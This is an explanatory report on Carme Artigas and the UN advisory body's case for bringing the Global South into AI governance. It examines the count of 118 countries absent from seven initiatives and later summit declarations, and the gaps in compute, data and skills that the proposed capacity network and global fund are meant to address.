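# Carme Artigas on including the Global South in AI governance

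## Carme Artigas, the UN advisory body and the existing AI forums

Carme Artigas is a Spanish specialist in AI policy. In 2023 she negotiated the European Union's AI Act on behalf of the EU's governments, and late that year she became co-chair of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts the UN asked how the world should govern AI. She wants AI governance to include the Global South, the UN's loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. She argues that most countries have no seat in the forums where governments discuss AI rules, and that they lack the computing power, data and skills to benefit from AI. She wants the UN to fill these gaps, working alongside the groups and summits through which richer countries already coordinate.

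Artigas became Spain's first Secretary of State for Digitalization and AI in 2020 and held the post until the end of 2023. In that time she introduced a national AI strategy, a plan for digital skills and a charter of digital rights, according to UN News' *The UN's role in setting international rules on AI*. The AI Act fell to her because Spain held the rotating chair of the Council, where EU governments negotiate laws, in the second half of 2023. The country in the chair negotiates the final text with the European Parliament, and the two sides reached a deal that December. The Act is binding law that bans a few uses of AI and places duties on others that increase with the risk. After leaving government, Artigas became a senior fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, where she works on AI and geopolitics, according to South Summit's *Carme Artigas*, a speaker biography.

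### The advisory body

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, formed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023, three years after he first proposed it. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), includes the terms of reference. Members were to analyse the international governance of AI and make recommendations, first in an interim report by the end of 2023 and then in a fuller one by the end of August 2024. They could not make rules. They could suggest functions and a timeline for a new international AI agency, though in the end they did not recommend one for the time being. A small, donor-funded secretariat in the office of Guterres's technology envoy supported them. They also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives", so they had little room to propose that the UN replace the G7 or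 the OECD.

Guterres chose the members from government nominations and a public call. The terms provided for 38 members and a secretary, which is why some accounts give 38 people and others 39. The members came from 33 countries, according to an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025). James Manyika, a senior Google executive born in Zimbabwe, co-chaired the body with Artigas. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft were also members. Members from government included Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, and Philip Thigo, a technology adviser to Kenya's government. Others were academics or campaigners, such as the South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem and Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital rights lawyer.

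All 39 members served in a personal capacity, and the final report is a majority consensus. "No member is expected to endorse every single point," the advisory body warned at the front of the report. A sentence from it is therefore evidence of what most members would accept, and Artigas accepted it in broad terms, but it is not a quotation from her. An essay she signed with three colleagues is closer to her own view, and an interview is closer still. The distinction is useful because her spoken claims are sometimes bolder than the text she helped negotiate.

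The members consulted more than 2,000 people and reviewed over 250 written submissions. Their seven recommendations included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for countries short of AI resources and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital cooperation, and included several of the recommendations in it, according to the OECD's database entry. The claim in Artigas's South Summit biography that the General Assembly adopted the report itself in September 2024 is an overstatement.

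### The forums that already existed

Many AI governance initiatives already existed when the UN created its advisory body. Governments had been agreeing on AI principles since 2019, mostly through plurilateral initiatives, which are agreements or forums that some states join but that are not open to all on equal terms from the start.

The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They call for AI that is fair, transparent, safe and accountable, but are not legally binding. Countries outside the organisation may subscribe to them, as Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have done, but OECD members decided the final text. The G20 endorsed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's a few weeks after the OECD first adopted them. The G20 principles are also voluntary, and no country can apply to join the G20, but its members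 include Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa.

The Global Partnership on AI launched in 2020 with fifteen founding members, including India and Mexico. It ran expert projects on subjects such as data governance and the future of work but made no binding rules. Governments that wanted to join had to endorse the OECD principles and win the existing members' approval. In 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's work on AI.

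The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. Its leaders began the Hiroshima process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and by the end of October they had published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. Since 2024 other governments have been able to join a "friends group" that supports the process, but the G7 itself admits no applicants.

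The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU, produced the only binding instrument in this group. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024 and binds the states that ratify it. Eleven countries from outside the organisation, including Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay but no African state, helped to draft it and may sign it. Other non-member countries can join only by invitation, after the convention enters into force.

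The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The host decides whom to invite, and the declarations have no legal force. The New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South, according to *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from the South Centre, a Geneva think tank of developing countries.

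### Her argument from 2023 to 2026

On 21 December 2023, the day the advisory body released its interim report, Project Syndicate published *What Global AI Governance Must Do*, an essay by four members of the body's executive committee: Artigas, Manyika, the American political scientist Ian Bremmer and the former Dutch member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Bremmer, Artigas and colleagues (2023) called the efforts of the G7, the EU and the United States encouraging, but objected that none was universal. They wrote that a handful of chief executives and market actors in a few countries were driving AI, while the voices of the majority, above all from the Global South, "have been absent from governance discussions".

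From this they argued that AI poses challenges that call for a coordinated global response, and that only the UN has the "inclusive legitimacy" to organise one. The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which rests on the UN's membership of nearly every state. They did not ask how well the UN has regulated other technologies or how fast it can act, and they did not count who had been absent from which forums. The sentence is plausible as a claim about the majority of countries, but it is weak evidence.

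The rest of the essay sets out five principles and a list of proposals. The first principle is that solutions should fit local conditions, since failing to use AI well (a "missed use") can also worsen inequality. The others are that AI should serve the public interest, that regional rules should fit together, that governance should protect privacy and human agency, and that all of it should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and the UN's development goals. The essay calls for wide access to computing power, data and talent, and for help with broadband and electricity where these are unreliable. It also calls for objective assessments of where AI is heading, an observatory for its social effects, and a capacity to respond to destabilising incidents as central banks respond to financial crises. The last proposals go well beyond representation, to accountability and "even enforcement action".

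A week later, on her final day in office, Artigas made the first point much more strongly. Asked by UN News what set the current wave of AI apart, she said that the UN had to take up the subject because until then only a handful of firms and states had been discussing it, "all of them in the Global North". In the same interview she called the UN the only global body able to gather so many different views, and said it was "a little bit naive" to ask for a pause in AI research. She was not very worried about robots wiping out humanity, but she saw a danger that people would no longer be able to believe what they see, hear or read.

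Taken literally, the remark about the Global North is wrong. Eight weeks before she made it, 28 countries and the EU had signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they agreed to cooperate on the risks of the most capable AI systems. The signatories included Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all of which the UN's trade statisticians class as developing. Spain also signed, while Artigas was its Secretary of State for AI. The remark is still wrong if she meant only the hosts, because the Global Partnership on AI had held its annual summit in New Delhi two weeks before she spoke. And in 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that nearly every country in the world had the chance to negotiate.

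A weaker version of the claim still holds. Three of Africa's 54 countries signed at Bletchley, the British government had drawn up the guest list, and a signature proves little about influence. In *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC described the summits from Bletchley to Paris as captured by corporate and government interests of the Global North. Its evidence is that civil society groups had no place in the negotiations in Paris or New Delhi. The South Centre, by contrast, praised New Delhi as an inclusive and democratic space. Both may be right, since TEDIC was writing about campaigners and the South Centre largely about states. But if TEDIC is right, holding a summit in the South does not by itself give people there a say, which is a harder problem than the one Artigas described in 2023.

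Artigas told an industry gathering in Santander in early September 2024 that only seven countries belonged to all the major international initiatives on AI governance and that 118 belonged to none, according to the Spanish trade publication Newsbook (2024). This is a much more careful statement than the one she made the previous December, because it allows for countries that belong to some of the initiatives. She also distinguished the ethical guidelines that large technology companies write for themselves from governance, by which she meant the mechanisms that make such guidelines apply. She warned that there would be no global governance at all if states did not approve the advisory body's proposals.

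According to Newsbook, Artigas then moved from some countries' absence from AI governance forums to their absence from the AI industry. She said the North was developing AI with its own data, chips and computing capacity, and that nobody could expect equal benefits without equal access. The two complaints are separate, since a country can sign every declaration and still own no data centre, and China has one of the world's two largest AI industries but does not belong to the G7 or the OECD.

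Her praise for the AI Act in the same talk fits poorly with her argument. She said Europe had marked out a path that more than 60 countries, including China and the United States, had already followed. This gave Europe too much credit, since China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, before negotiators had agreed on the Act, and the United States had no comparable federal law. Even if she were right, 27 governments would have written rules that some 60 others adopted without having had a vote on them, which is close to the pattern she objects to when the G7 or the OECD writes the rules.

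She made a version of that objection in Abu Dhabi in December 2024. Essaid (2024), in *How AI bias is impacting the Global South*, reported her view that today's technology serves the interests of the Global North, and that countries in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and much of Asia are adopting global AI policies that might work against them. Her complaint here has shifted from who attends to the results, which include biased systems, data that leave most people out, and "missed opportunities for these countries". This is a better argument for including them than their absence alone, because it identifies a harm. To support it, she would need examples of policies that hurt countries that had no part in writing them.

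Artigas made her main statements on the Global South in 2023 and 2024. In 2026 she wrote and spoke about the AI industry and Europe. *La IA se ha caído de un guindo* (Artigas, 2026), an opinion piece for the Spanish news site elDiario.es, takes its title from a Spanish idiom for naivety, which it applies to AI. In it she accused the industry of knowing its own risks for years and avoiding oversight for just as long. In October she told the magazine Agenda Pública, at the Foro La Toja conference in Galicia, that Europe has the right to set its own rules for the large technology companies even though it depends on their models and infrastructure (Esteban García, 2026, *Carme Artigas*). She pointed out that Europeans also depend on energy companies and still regulate them. She also wanted the EU to decide which parts of the AI supply chain it means to control, giving priority to energy and industrial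 data.

The energy comparison bears on her older argument, though she may not have intended it to. If dependence on foreign suppliers does not stop Europe from making rules, it need not stop Kenya or Brazil either, and a shortage of computing power would be a weaker reason for their silence than it first appears. But Europe, unlike most countries, has a market of some 450 million people that no large AI company wants to lose.

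## How the count of 118 absent countries was made and what it shows

Artigas said in Santander that seven countries take part in every major AI governance initiative and 118 take part in none. These figures come from a chart in the advisory body's final report and are the main evidence for her claim about missing seats.

### The seven initiatives and the counting rule

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence looked at seven initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD's AI principles (2019), the G20's AI principles (2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention (2022–2024), a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022), a statement by G7 ministers on the Hiroshima process (2023), the Bletchley Declaration (2023) and the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit (2024). A country counted as a party if its own government had endorsed the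 text or, for the Council of Europe, had joined the drafting. Membership in the European Union or the African Union did not by itself make a country a party.

Of the UN's 193 member states, 75 were party to at least one of the seven initiatives and 118 were party to none. Of the 75, 7 countries were party to all seven initiatives, 2 to six, 5 to five, 7 to four, 10 to three, 23 to two and 21 to one. The 118 absent countries were 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of the 23 in Eastern Europe. The UN's Western group, which also includes Australia, Canada and the United States, had no absent countries. The only African states party to any of the initiatives were Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa.

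The count ignores population, so Tuvalu has the same weight as Bangladesh. The 118 countries make up 61 per cent of the UN's members but have about 2.3 billion inhabitants, a little over a quarter of the world's people, because Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Nigeria each belong to at least two of the initiatives. The absent countries include Bahrain, Malaysia, Morocco, Pakistan, Qatar, Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Vietnam, which were all among the top 60 in the ranking of AI capacity that the advisory body used.

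### What other methods would give

Anyone with the membership lists can redo the count, and the result matches the published figure for every region. They can also use the lists to work out what counts other choices would have produced.

| Method | Countries party to none |
|---|---|
| As published in 2024 | 118 |
| Without the G7 statement | 118 |
| Without the Council of Europe's drafting group | 134 |
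| With African Union membership counted as participation | 70 |
| With the Paris and New Delhi declarations added | 87 |
| With UNESCO's 2021 recommendation added | about 0 |

The advisory body's sample included a G7 statement, which only G7 members could sign, so no more than seven countries could be party to every initiative. Without that statement, the number rises to nine, with the addition of Australia and Türkiye. The count of 118 countries that are party to none is the same either way, because every G7 member also belongs to other initiatives.

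The Council of Europe affects the count more. Monaco and San Marino count as participants because they belong to the Council, whose members drafted the convention, while Ethiopia, with some 130 million people, counts as absent. Sixteen countries count as participants only because of this drafting group. They are Uruguay and fifteen Council members, namely ten Eastern European states, four very small Western ones and Cyprus, which the UN places in its Asia-Pacific group. Without the drafting group, Europe would still be far better represented than Africa, but its score would no longer be almost perfect. Removing any one of the other six initiatives changes the total by at most two.

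The advisory body left out regional initiatives, which also favours Europe. The Council of Europe is a regional organisation, but its convention counted as interregional because countries from elsewhere helped to write it. The African Union's work on AI did not qualify. All 48 of the absent African states belong to the African Union, so counting membership as participation would cut the total to 70, though this is hypothetical because the African Union had endorsed none of the seven texts. Membership of the European Union did not count as participation either, but this made no difference to its members because each qualified in its own right.

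Leaving out the UN itself affects the count far more than any other choice. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024 had the support of nearly every state, and adding any of them would reduce the number of absent countries to about zero. The advisory body disclosed this exclusion in a footnote and put "non-United Nations" in the chart's title. The exclusion is reasonable for a study of what happens outside the UN, but it means the chart cannot support the claim that 118 countries have no part in international AI governance. Someone quoting the number in a speech can easily leave out the words "non-United Nations".

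Two more of the advisory body's footnotes limit what the count can show. In one, the body concedes that the initiatives "are not always directly comparable", since some come from standing organisations and others began with invitations to like-minded countries. In the other, it notes that attendance at the AI summits has been erratic. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul statement six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand endorsed only Seoul. The lists of names in the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) and the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) confirm this. A missing signature can mean that a country was not invited, that it declined, or that it sent no minister that week, and the chart does not distinguish between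 these cases.

### How Artigas uses the figures

In PBS's *U.N. Report Warns AI May Increase Global Tech Inequality* (2024), an interview from the week the final report came out, the correspondent Hari Sreenivasan brought up the figures of seven and 118 countries and asked whether most of the world risked being left behind. Artigas agreed, and warned that an "AI divide" would come on top of the existing digital one. She argued that countries should benefit equally, that this requires equal access to the technology, and that to get equal access they must take part in the new bodies the UN was proposing. The last step is the weak one, because none of the seven initiatives distributes computing power or data, and a country that had joined them all would have gained little beyond a say in governance.

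In Abu Dhabi that December, Artigas used the figures herself. Essaid reported that a few countries were leading "roughly 40" international AI conferences and initiatives, then quoted Artigas as saying that the G7 countries "are party of all of them" and reported her statement that 118 countries were party to none. A reader would conclude that both statements covered all 40 initiatives, but the count of 118 came from a sample of seven. It is not clear whether Artigas or the newspaper joined the two numbers, but the final report does not support the claim about 40.

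She also told her hosts that the United Arab Emirates had taken part in only two of the initiatives and was "not even sitting in the table for the most relevant discussions around AI policy". The number is right, but the two were Bletchley and Seoul, the meetings where governments discussed the most capable models. The United States attended both, and the Emirates' AI minister was a member of Artigas's advisory body. The count is a poor measure of exclusion, because it gives one of the richest states in the Gulf the same score as Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

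### Who signed in Paris and New Delhi

The count stops in May 2024, and the advisory body expected its analysis to be out of date within months. Two more summits have issued declarations since then.

In Paris, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed, according to the list published by the AI Action Summit (2025). Only five of the countries were among the 118: Cambodia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Morocco and Thailand. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Adding Paris to the sample reduces the number of countries party to everything in it from seven to five, but this is not evidence that the two countries had lost their voice on AI.

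Many more of the 118 absent countries joined at New Delhi. The AI Impact Summit (2026) listed 87 states as endorsing its declaration, plus the EU and a UN fund for agriculture, and 28 of the 87 had been among the 118. These 28 included Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Nepal, Tanzania, Cuba and Iran. The United States, China and Russia also endorsed the declaration. By 24 February the total had reached 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), and the late additions included Guatemala, another of the 118.

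With both declarations added, 87 countries were party to none of the initiatives in late February 2026: 39 in Africa, 29 in Asia and the Pacific, 18 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and Belarus. The figure of 118 is correct for the countries absent from seven initiatives in mid-2024, but it is no longer current, and anyone who quotes it should give the date and the sample. In July 2026 the UN also began its Global Dialogue, which is open to every member state.

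One objection to the count is that several of the initiatives, such as the OECD's principles, already let outside countries sign up. The advisory body answered that such openness might not bring in enough countries fast enough. By 2024, five years after the OECD adopted its principles, Egypt was the only African state that had subscribed to them, which supports this answer. In New Delhi, however, 29 of the 118 signed within days, so evidently many governments will sign a text on AI if a host invites them and the text requires little of them. But a government that signs a finished document has had no say in its contents, so letting more countries sign can reduce the number of absent countries without giving any of them influence.

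The most damaging objection to the count is that having a seat is not the same as having influence. TEDIC's complaint about the negotiating tables in Paris and New Delhi concerned civil society groups. It called their participation "largely symbolic" and said the real inequality was in the power to set agendas. It proposed regional meetings before each UN dialogue, with the right to put items on the agenda, and public records in several languages. A count of signatures doesn't measure influence over the agenda. It also misses many countries that attended, since more than 100 sent participants to Paris and 58 signed, and it treats a government that wrote a paragraph the same as one that read it on the day. A better measure would record who drafted the text, who proposed the topics and whose amendments survived. Nobody seems to have compiled such a record for the seven initiatives.

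The declaration that countries joined in New Delhi also commits them to little. It mostly takes note of voluntary charters, platforms and playbooks, and on security it recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described a week of large investments and few binding commitments, and reported mixed feelings among some who had hoped for a real shift in governance. The 27 countries at the AI Seoul Summit had gone further. Their statement was not binding either, but the ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which an advanced model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The dangers they named included help with chemical or biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight. The comparison is imperfect because the hosts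 chose different themes and American policy on AI changed between the two meetings, but it is some evidence that a text becomes vaguer as more governments have to agree to it.

### Equity and effectiveness

The advisory body accepted that early initiatives may reasonably be selective while governments are still experimenting, but argued that representation becomes more important as governance matures.

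The advisory body's first reason is equity, meaning that people affected by a technology should have a meaningful role in decisions about it. This principle is hard to dispute, but it does not settle which decisions or how large a role. The body also made a testable claim, that major initiatives neglect the priorities of absent regions. The priorities it named were the governance of training data, access to computing power, help with building capacity, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict.

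The summit texts partly support this. In Seoul, ministers promised to promote AI education and joint research with developing countries, but only in general terms and in far less detail than they gave to severe risks. The New Delhi summit had a host from the Global South and three times as many signatories, and its text had separate sections on access to AI resources and worker training. Neither text treats armed conflict as a subject for governance. The choice of host and guests seems to influence the agenda, which is necessary for the equity argument, although one summit is a small sample.

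Emrys Schoemaker, who heads digital work at the UN University's Centre for Policy Research, argues in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (2026) that standards contain the assumptions of those who write them, that the burden of adapting falls on everyone else, and that early advantages compound. This is more persuasive than an appeal to fairness alone because it explains how absence leads to harm. TEDIC gives something like an example when it objects that regulatory models such as the EU's AI Act presuppose mature institutions and a stable administration, which Paraguay mostly lacks. But the AI Act is EU law, so Paraguay would have had no vote on it even if it had signed all seven of the sampled texts. If the rules that burden outsiders most are the domestic laws of large markets, seats in voluntary forums will repair only a small part of the inequity. Artigas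 allowed for some of this when she told PBS that Europe had settled regulation in its own way and that this "doesn't need to work for everyone". She asked only for a shared minimum based on human rights and international law.

It is also unclear who equity is for, because the Global South is not one bloc. TEDIC itself complains that in India the term was a label imposed from outside on very different countries. At the General Assembly in September 2026, developing nations called for a greater role in making the rules, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). But governments outside the West wanted different things. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) records that Türkiye's president asked for a UN convention on AI, while South Korea's proposed a global hub to give every country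 access to the technology's basic benefits. Pakistan supported slowing the development of the most advanced systems, on condition that this did not become "a new form of gatekeeping". Türkiye and South Korea are hardly outsiders, since they take part in six and five of the seven initiatives respectively, while Pakistan takes part in none.

The case for wider membership still holds despite these differences, and in one respect they help it. If the South had a single position, India and Brazil could present it for the other governments. Because its governments differ, Nepal cannot count on India to speak for it. But a forum with 193 members has to reconcile far more positions, and the advisory body accepted that global governance of every aspect of AI would be impossible because states' interests diverge so much.

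The second reason is effectiveness. The advisory body argued that rules with gaps in coverage encourage a "race to the bottom", in which governments attract companies by weakening safeguards, and that countries need each other's help with incidents that cross borders. It added that red lines, such as a ban on a particular kind of system, will be enforceable only if all states accept them. Artigas said on PBS that "we cannot compete for safety", though countries may compete for markets and talent.

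This argument is not convincing for the most advanced systems, because a few companies build them, most of them in the United States and China. An agreement that bound only those two countries would cover nearly all such systems. The advisory body conceded that summits had helped a group of 20 to 30 countries align on safety. It also noted that the most advanced systems, arguably the most important to control, were becoming more expensive. Rising costs keep the number of builders small, which makes universal membership less urgent for controlling these systems.

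However, according to the same footnote, any given system gets cheaper over time. Many will later be able to run systems that only a few companies can build today. A country will then matter because of the machines on its territory and the people who use them, even if it has no AI developer of its own, and gaps in coverage could do real damage. Malaysia has some of the largest data centres in Southeast Asia, many of them built for foreign companies, but by late February 2026 it had joined none of the seven initiatives or the two later declarations.

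## Compute, data and skills: the gaps and the proposed remedies

Artigas wants the Global South to have more than seats in forums. She told PBS in September 2024 that less developed countries need "data, computing capabilities, and talent" to build their own AI. A country has a capacity gap if it lacks any of these, or the electricity and internet connections they depend on.

Three months later, in Abu Dhabi, she put the point more sharply. Essaid reported that she called the Global South's exclusion "a new way of techno-colonialism", in which some countries develop the technology and the rest of the world consumes it. In the same article, Bhavish Aggarwal, founder of the ride-hailing company Ola, said that India produces about a fifth of the world's digital data but stores only a tenth of that itself. The rest goes to data centres that mostly belong to big technology companies, which process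 it and sell the results back to Indian institutions in dollars. This resembles colonial trade, in which raw material leaves and finished goods return. Aggarwal had an interest in the argument, since he had founded an Indian AI company the year before, but the worry is common. Khan (2026) reports in *AI investment divergence posing challenges for least developed nations* that government ministers at an investment congress in September 2026 called for joint action against the colonisation of advanced technology.

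Most countries import their aircraft and medicines and are better off for it, so buying technology from abroad is not harmful in itself. The charge of colonialism requires something more, such as a product that works badly for the people who buy it or a supplier that can dictate terms to them. Artigas concentrated on the first problem.

### How missing data makes systems fail

On PBS she said the large general-purpose models are "only developed by data from the Global North". This is an exaggeration, because companies train these models on text from the whole web, including a lot written by people in China, Brazil and Mexico. But the imbalance is real, and it does harm.

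Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over a large set of examples. Suppose that 98 of every 100 examples come from one population and 2 from another, and that the finished model is right 95 per cent of the time for the larger group and 50 per cent for the smaller. Its overall accuracy is 94 per cent. A test drawn from the same sources will give that figure, so the developer has little reason to notice that yes-or-no answers for the smaller group are no better than chance. If that group is poor, the developer also has little commercial reason to fix the problem.

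The data gap is clearest in languages. Models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence pointed out that useful models of agriculture need data on climate, soil and crop management, which are often scarce. It also described people who hardly appear in any data. Someone without a birth record or transaction history may be unable to get credit or government benefits from a system that relies on them. Artificially generated data can fill only part of the gap.

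The body wrote that a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America, account for around half of the leading data sets in health care. A similar count from 2021 covered machine learning data sets of every kind, so the figure may not be specific to medicine.

### Where the compute is

The advisory body's most quoted statistic on compute is that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters capable of training large AI models is in a developing country. It added that only one African country has a cluster in the top 300, and that two countries have half of the world's largest data centres.

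The first of these claims is too strong. The body based it on the TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers. In June 2024 the top 100 included machines in China and Brazil, which the UN's trade statisticians class as developing. The claim is much more likely to be true of the poorest countries. The ranking is also a poor guide to AI. In a footnote, the body called it a proxy because most of the clusters lack graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work. Owners also choose whether to submit their machines, so the ranking leaves out many clusters that AI companies use.

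A more direct measurement gives a similar result. Epoch AI, a research institute, built a database of AI supercomputers and estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance and China about 15 per cent. All other countries, including rich ones, shared the remaining tenth. The database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the concentration is too great for better coverage to remove it. The compute gap also does not separate North from South very neatly, since China has far more compute than Spain.

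Most developers rent computing power over the internet, so they do not need a cluster nearby, but few firms in poor countries can afford the rental price. The advisory body knew of a company in the Global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run, and noted that owning the chips would have cost many times less.

The body was more modest about talent than Artigas's talk of techno-colonialism would suggest. It wrote that not every society needs large numbers of computer scientists to build its own models, but that all need people who understand what AI can and can't do, above all in government, whether they buy, borrow or build the technology. For example, a health ministry that cannot test a diagnostic system has to rely on the seller's claims about it.

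### What the expert survey found

In August 2024, shortly before the final report came out, the UN technology envoy's office surveyed more than 120 experts from 38 countries for the advisory body. About 70 of them, who reported relevant knowledge of poorer countries, rated thirteen barriers to using AI there for economic growth and the UN's development goals, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important).

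| Barrier | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Poorer technological and communications infrastructure | 4.46 |
| Less access to compute | 4.44 |
| Less ability to train people to build new models | 4.38 |
| Loss of trained people to other countries | 4.37 |
| Less ability to train people to apply existing models | 4.30 |
| More difficulty collecting new data | 4.28 |
| Less ability to access existing data sets | 4.17 |
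| Less access to existing models | 3.93 |
| Less ability to combine fragmented data | 3.91 |
| Lack of partnership between domestic actors | 3.86 |
| Lack of partnership with regional or international actors | 3.80 |
| Lack of effective domestic policy | 3.77 |
| Lack of international governance, interoperability or standards | 3.71 |

The ranking supports Artigas's claim about capacity, since compute, talent and data account for second through seventh place. But basic infrastructure, which she left off her list of three, came first, and the lack of international governance, which she and the advisory body focused on most, came last. If these experts are right, a government that had to choose should put a reliable power grid ahead of a seat at the next AI summit.

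Survey respondents still considered governance important. The lack of international governance received an average rating of 3.71, close to "important", and 34 per cent of respondents rated it very important, against 65 per cent for infrastructure. The question was also about using AI for development, while much of the case for a seat in AI governance concerns safety and fairness. The 70 experts, selected by a UN office, are a small and unrepresentative sample, so differences of a few hundredths between neighbouring barriers are not meaningful. The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is harder to dismiss, particularly because a body that was about to recommend more international governance had good reason to hope for a different order.

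The same experts expected richer countries to benefit sooner. Of those asked, 46 per cent thought that AI would probably have a major positive effect on the development goals within three years in high-income and upper-middle-income countries. Only 21 per cent expected this in poorer countries, and about four in ten thought it would take at least ten years there, if it happened at all. The richer group includes Brazil, China and South Africa, so this division too separates some countries of the Global South from others.

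### A network of training and computing centres

The advisory body proposed three remedies for the capacity gap. One is a capacity development network of UN-affiliated centres, with at least one or two in each region. The centres would train public officials to govern AI and give researchers and social entrepreneurs working on local problems access to trainers, computing time and data. They would also run online courses, safe environments for testing AI tools, and fellowships at universities and technology companies. The body modelled the network on CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of equipment that none could easily afford alone, but the network would be spread over many sites.

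Host governments, universities and companies would supply most of the resources, with help from the proposed fund. Part of the computing power would come from existing machines that are idle. Using them is sensible because chips lose value quickly whether or not anyone uses them, but it is also difficult because the machines differ, large jobs are hard to schedule, and an owner such as a weather service will want its own work to come first.

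The network has two other weaknesses. Most countries would not have a centre and would have to reach one over the internet, which is hard for countries whose main problem is infrastructure. The body supported calls for investment in electricity and connectivity, but its network would provide neither. Fellowships at foreign technology companies are also a good way to train engineers, but those engineers may not return home. The experts ranked such losses fourth among the thirteen barriers.

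By July 2025, Guterres had asked member states to consider creating centres and offering them to a UN-supported network, in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). Sharing computing power came up again in November 2026, at an AI safety summit that Barbados and the UN hosted in Bridgetown. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

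### A global fund for AI

The fund is the most important of the three proposals, because the network would depend on it for money. Governments, companies and foundations would contribute cash or services, and an independent board would distribute them. The fund would provide shared computing power, testing tools, data sets and a library of models for developers in countries that cannot afford their own. The advisory body had in mind small and medium-sized models for uses such as teaching farmers in their own language. It expected users to pay reasonable fees towards running costs.

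This is much less ambitious than what Artigas had described. In December 2023 she told UN News that the body was looking for ways to allow "universal accessibility of data, computer power, digital skills". On PBS she said that equal benefits require equal access. The final report promised only to put "a floor under the AI divide", and it expressly declined to guarantee computing power "that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire". A floor gives every country some minimum, but the gap between that minimum and the leading companies can keep growing even if the fund achieves everything its designers hoped. The body was still studying the question when she spoke to UN News, so she may have later accepted a more realistic answer, but she made the PBS remark about equal access in the week the report came out.

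The body put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including services in kind, which it said was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. The share has shrunk since then. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected to make about $200 billion in capital investments that year, much of it for AI, so the top of the UN's range is half a per cent of that. The range would pay for 5 to 14 training runs a year at $70 million each. It would not be enough for anyone to compete with the leading companies, but it could pay for a great deal of training and many small models.

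Guterres's financing plan of July 2025 defined the floor more exactly. It sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0 ("AI nascent"), where electricity and connections are unreliable and expertise is minimal, to tier 4, where countries develop the most advanced models. The fund would begin with $1 billion to $3 billion and concentrate on tier 0, and on tier 1 where appropriate. Most of the countries it targets would be least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island states. Over two to four years, it would bring a group of them to a minimum level of skills, compute, data and models, with a national AI strategy to guide their use. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy, compared with 59 per cent of all member states.

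Spread over those years, the plan comes to between $250 million and $1.5 billion a year, which is close to the advisory body's estimate. If the 92 countries that the UN counts in its three vulnerable groups shared the money equally, each would receive $11 million to $33 million in total. That is enough for a national AI centre and a lot of training, but not for a large data centre. Countries in the middle tiers, which have more engineers and more to gain from a large cluster, would mainly get help finding other lenders and donors.

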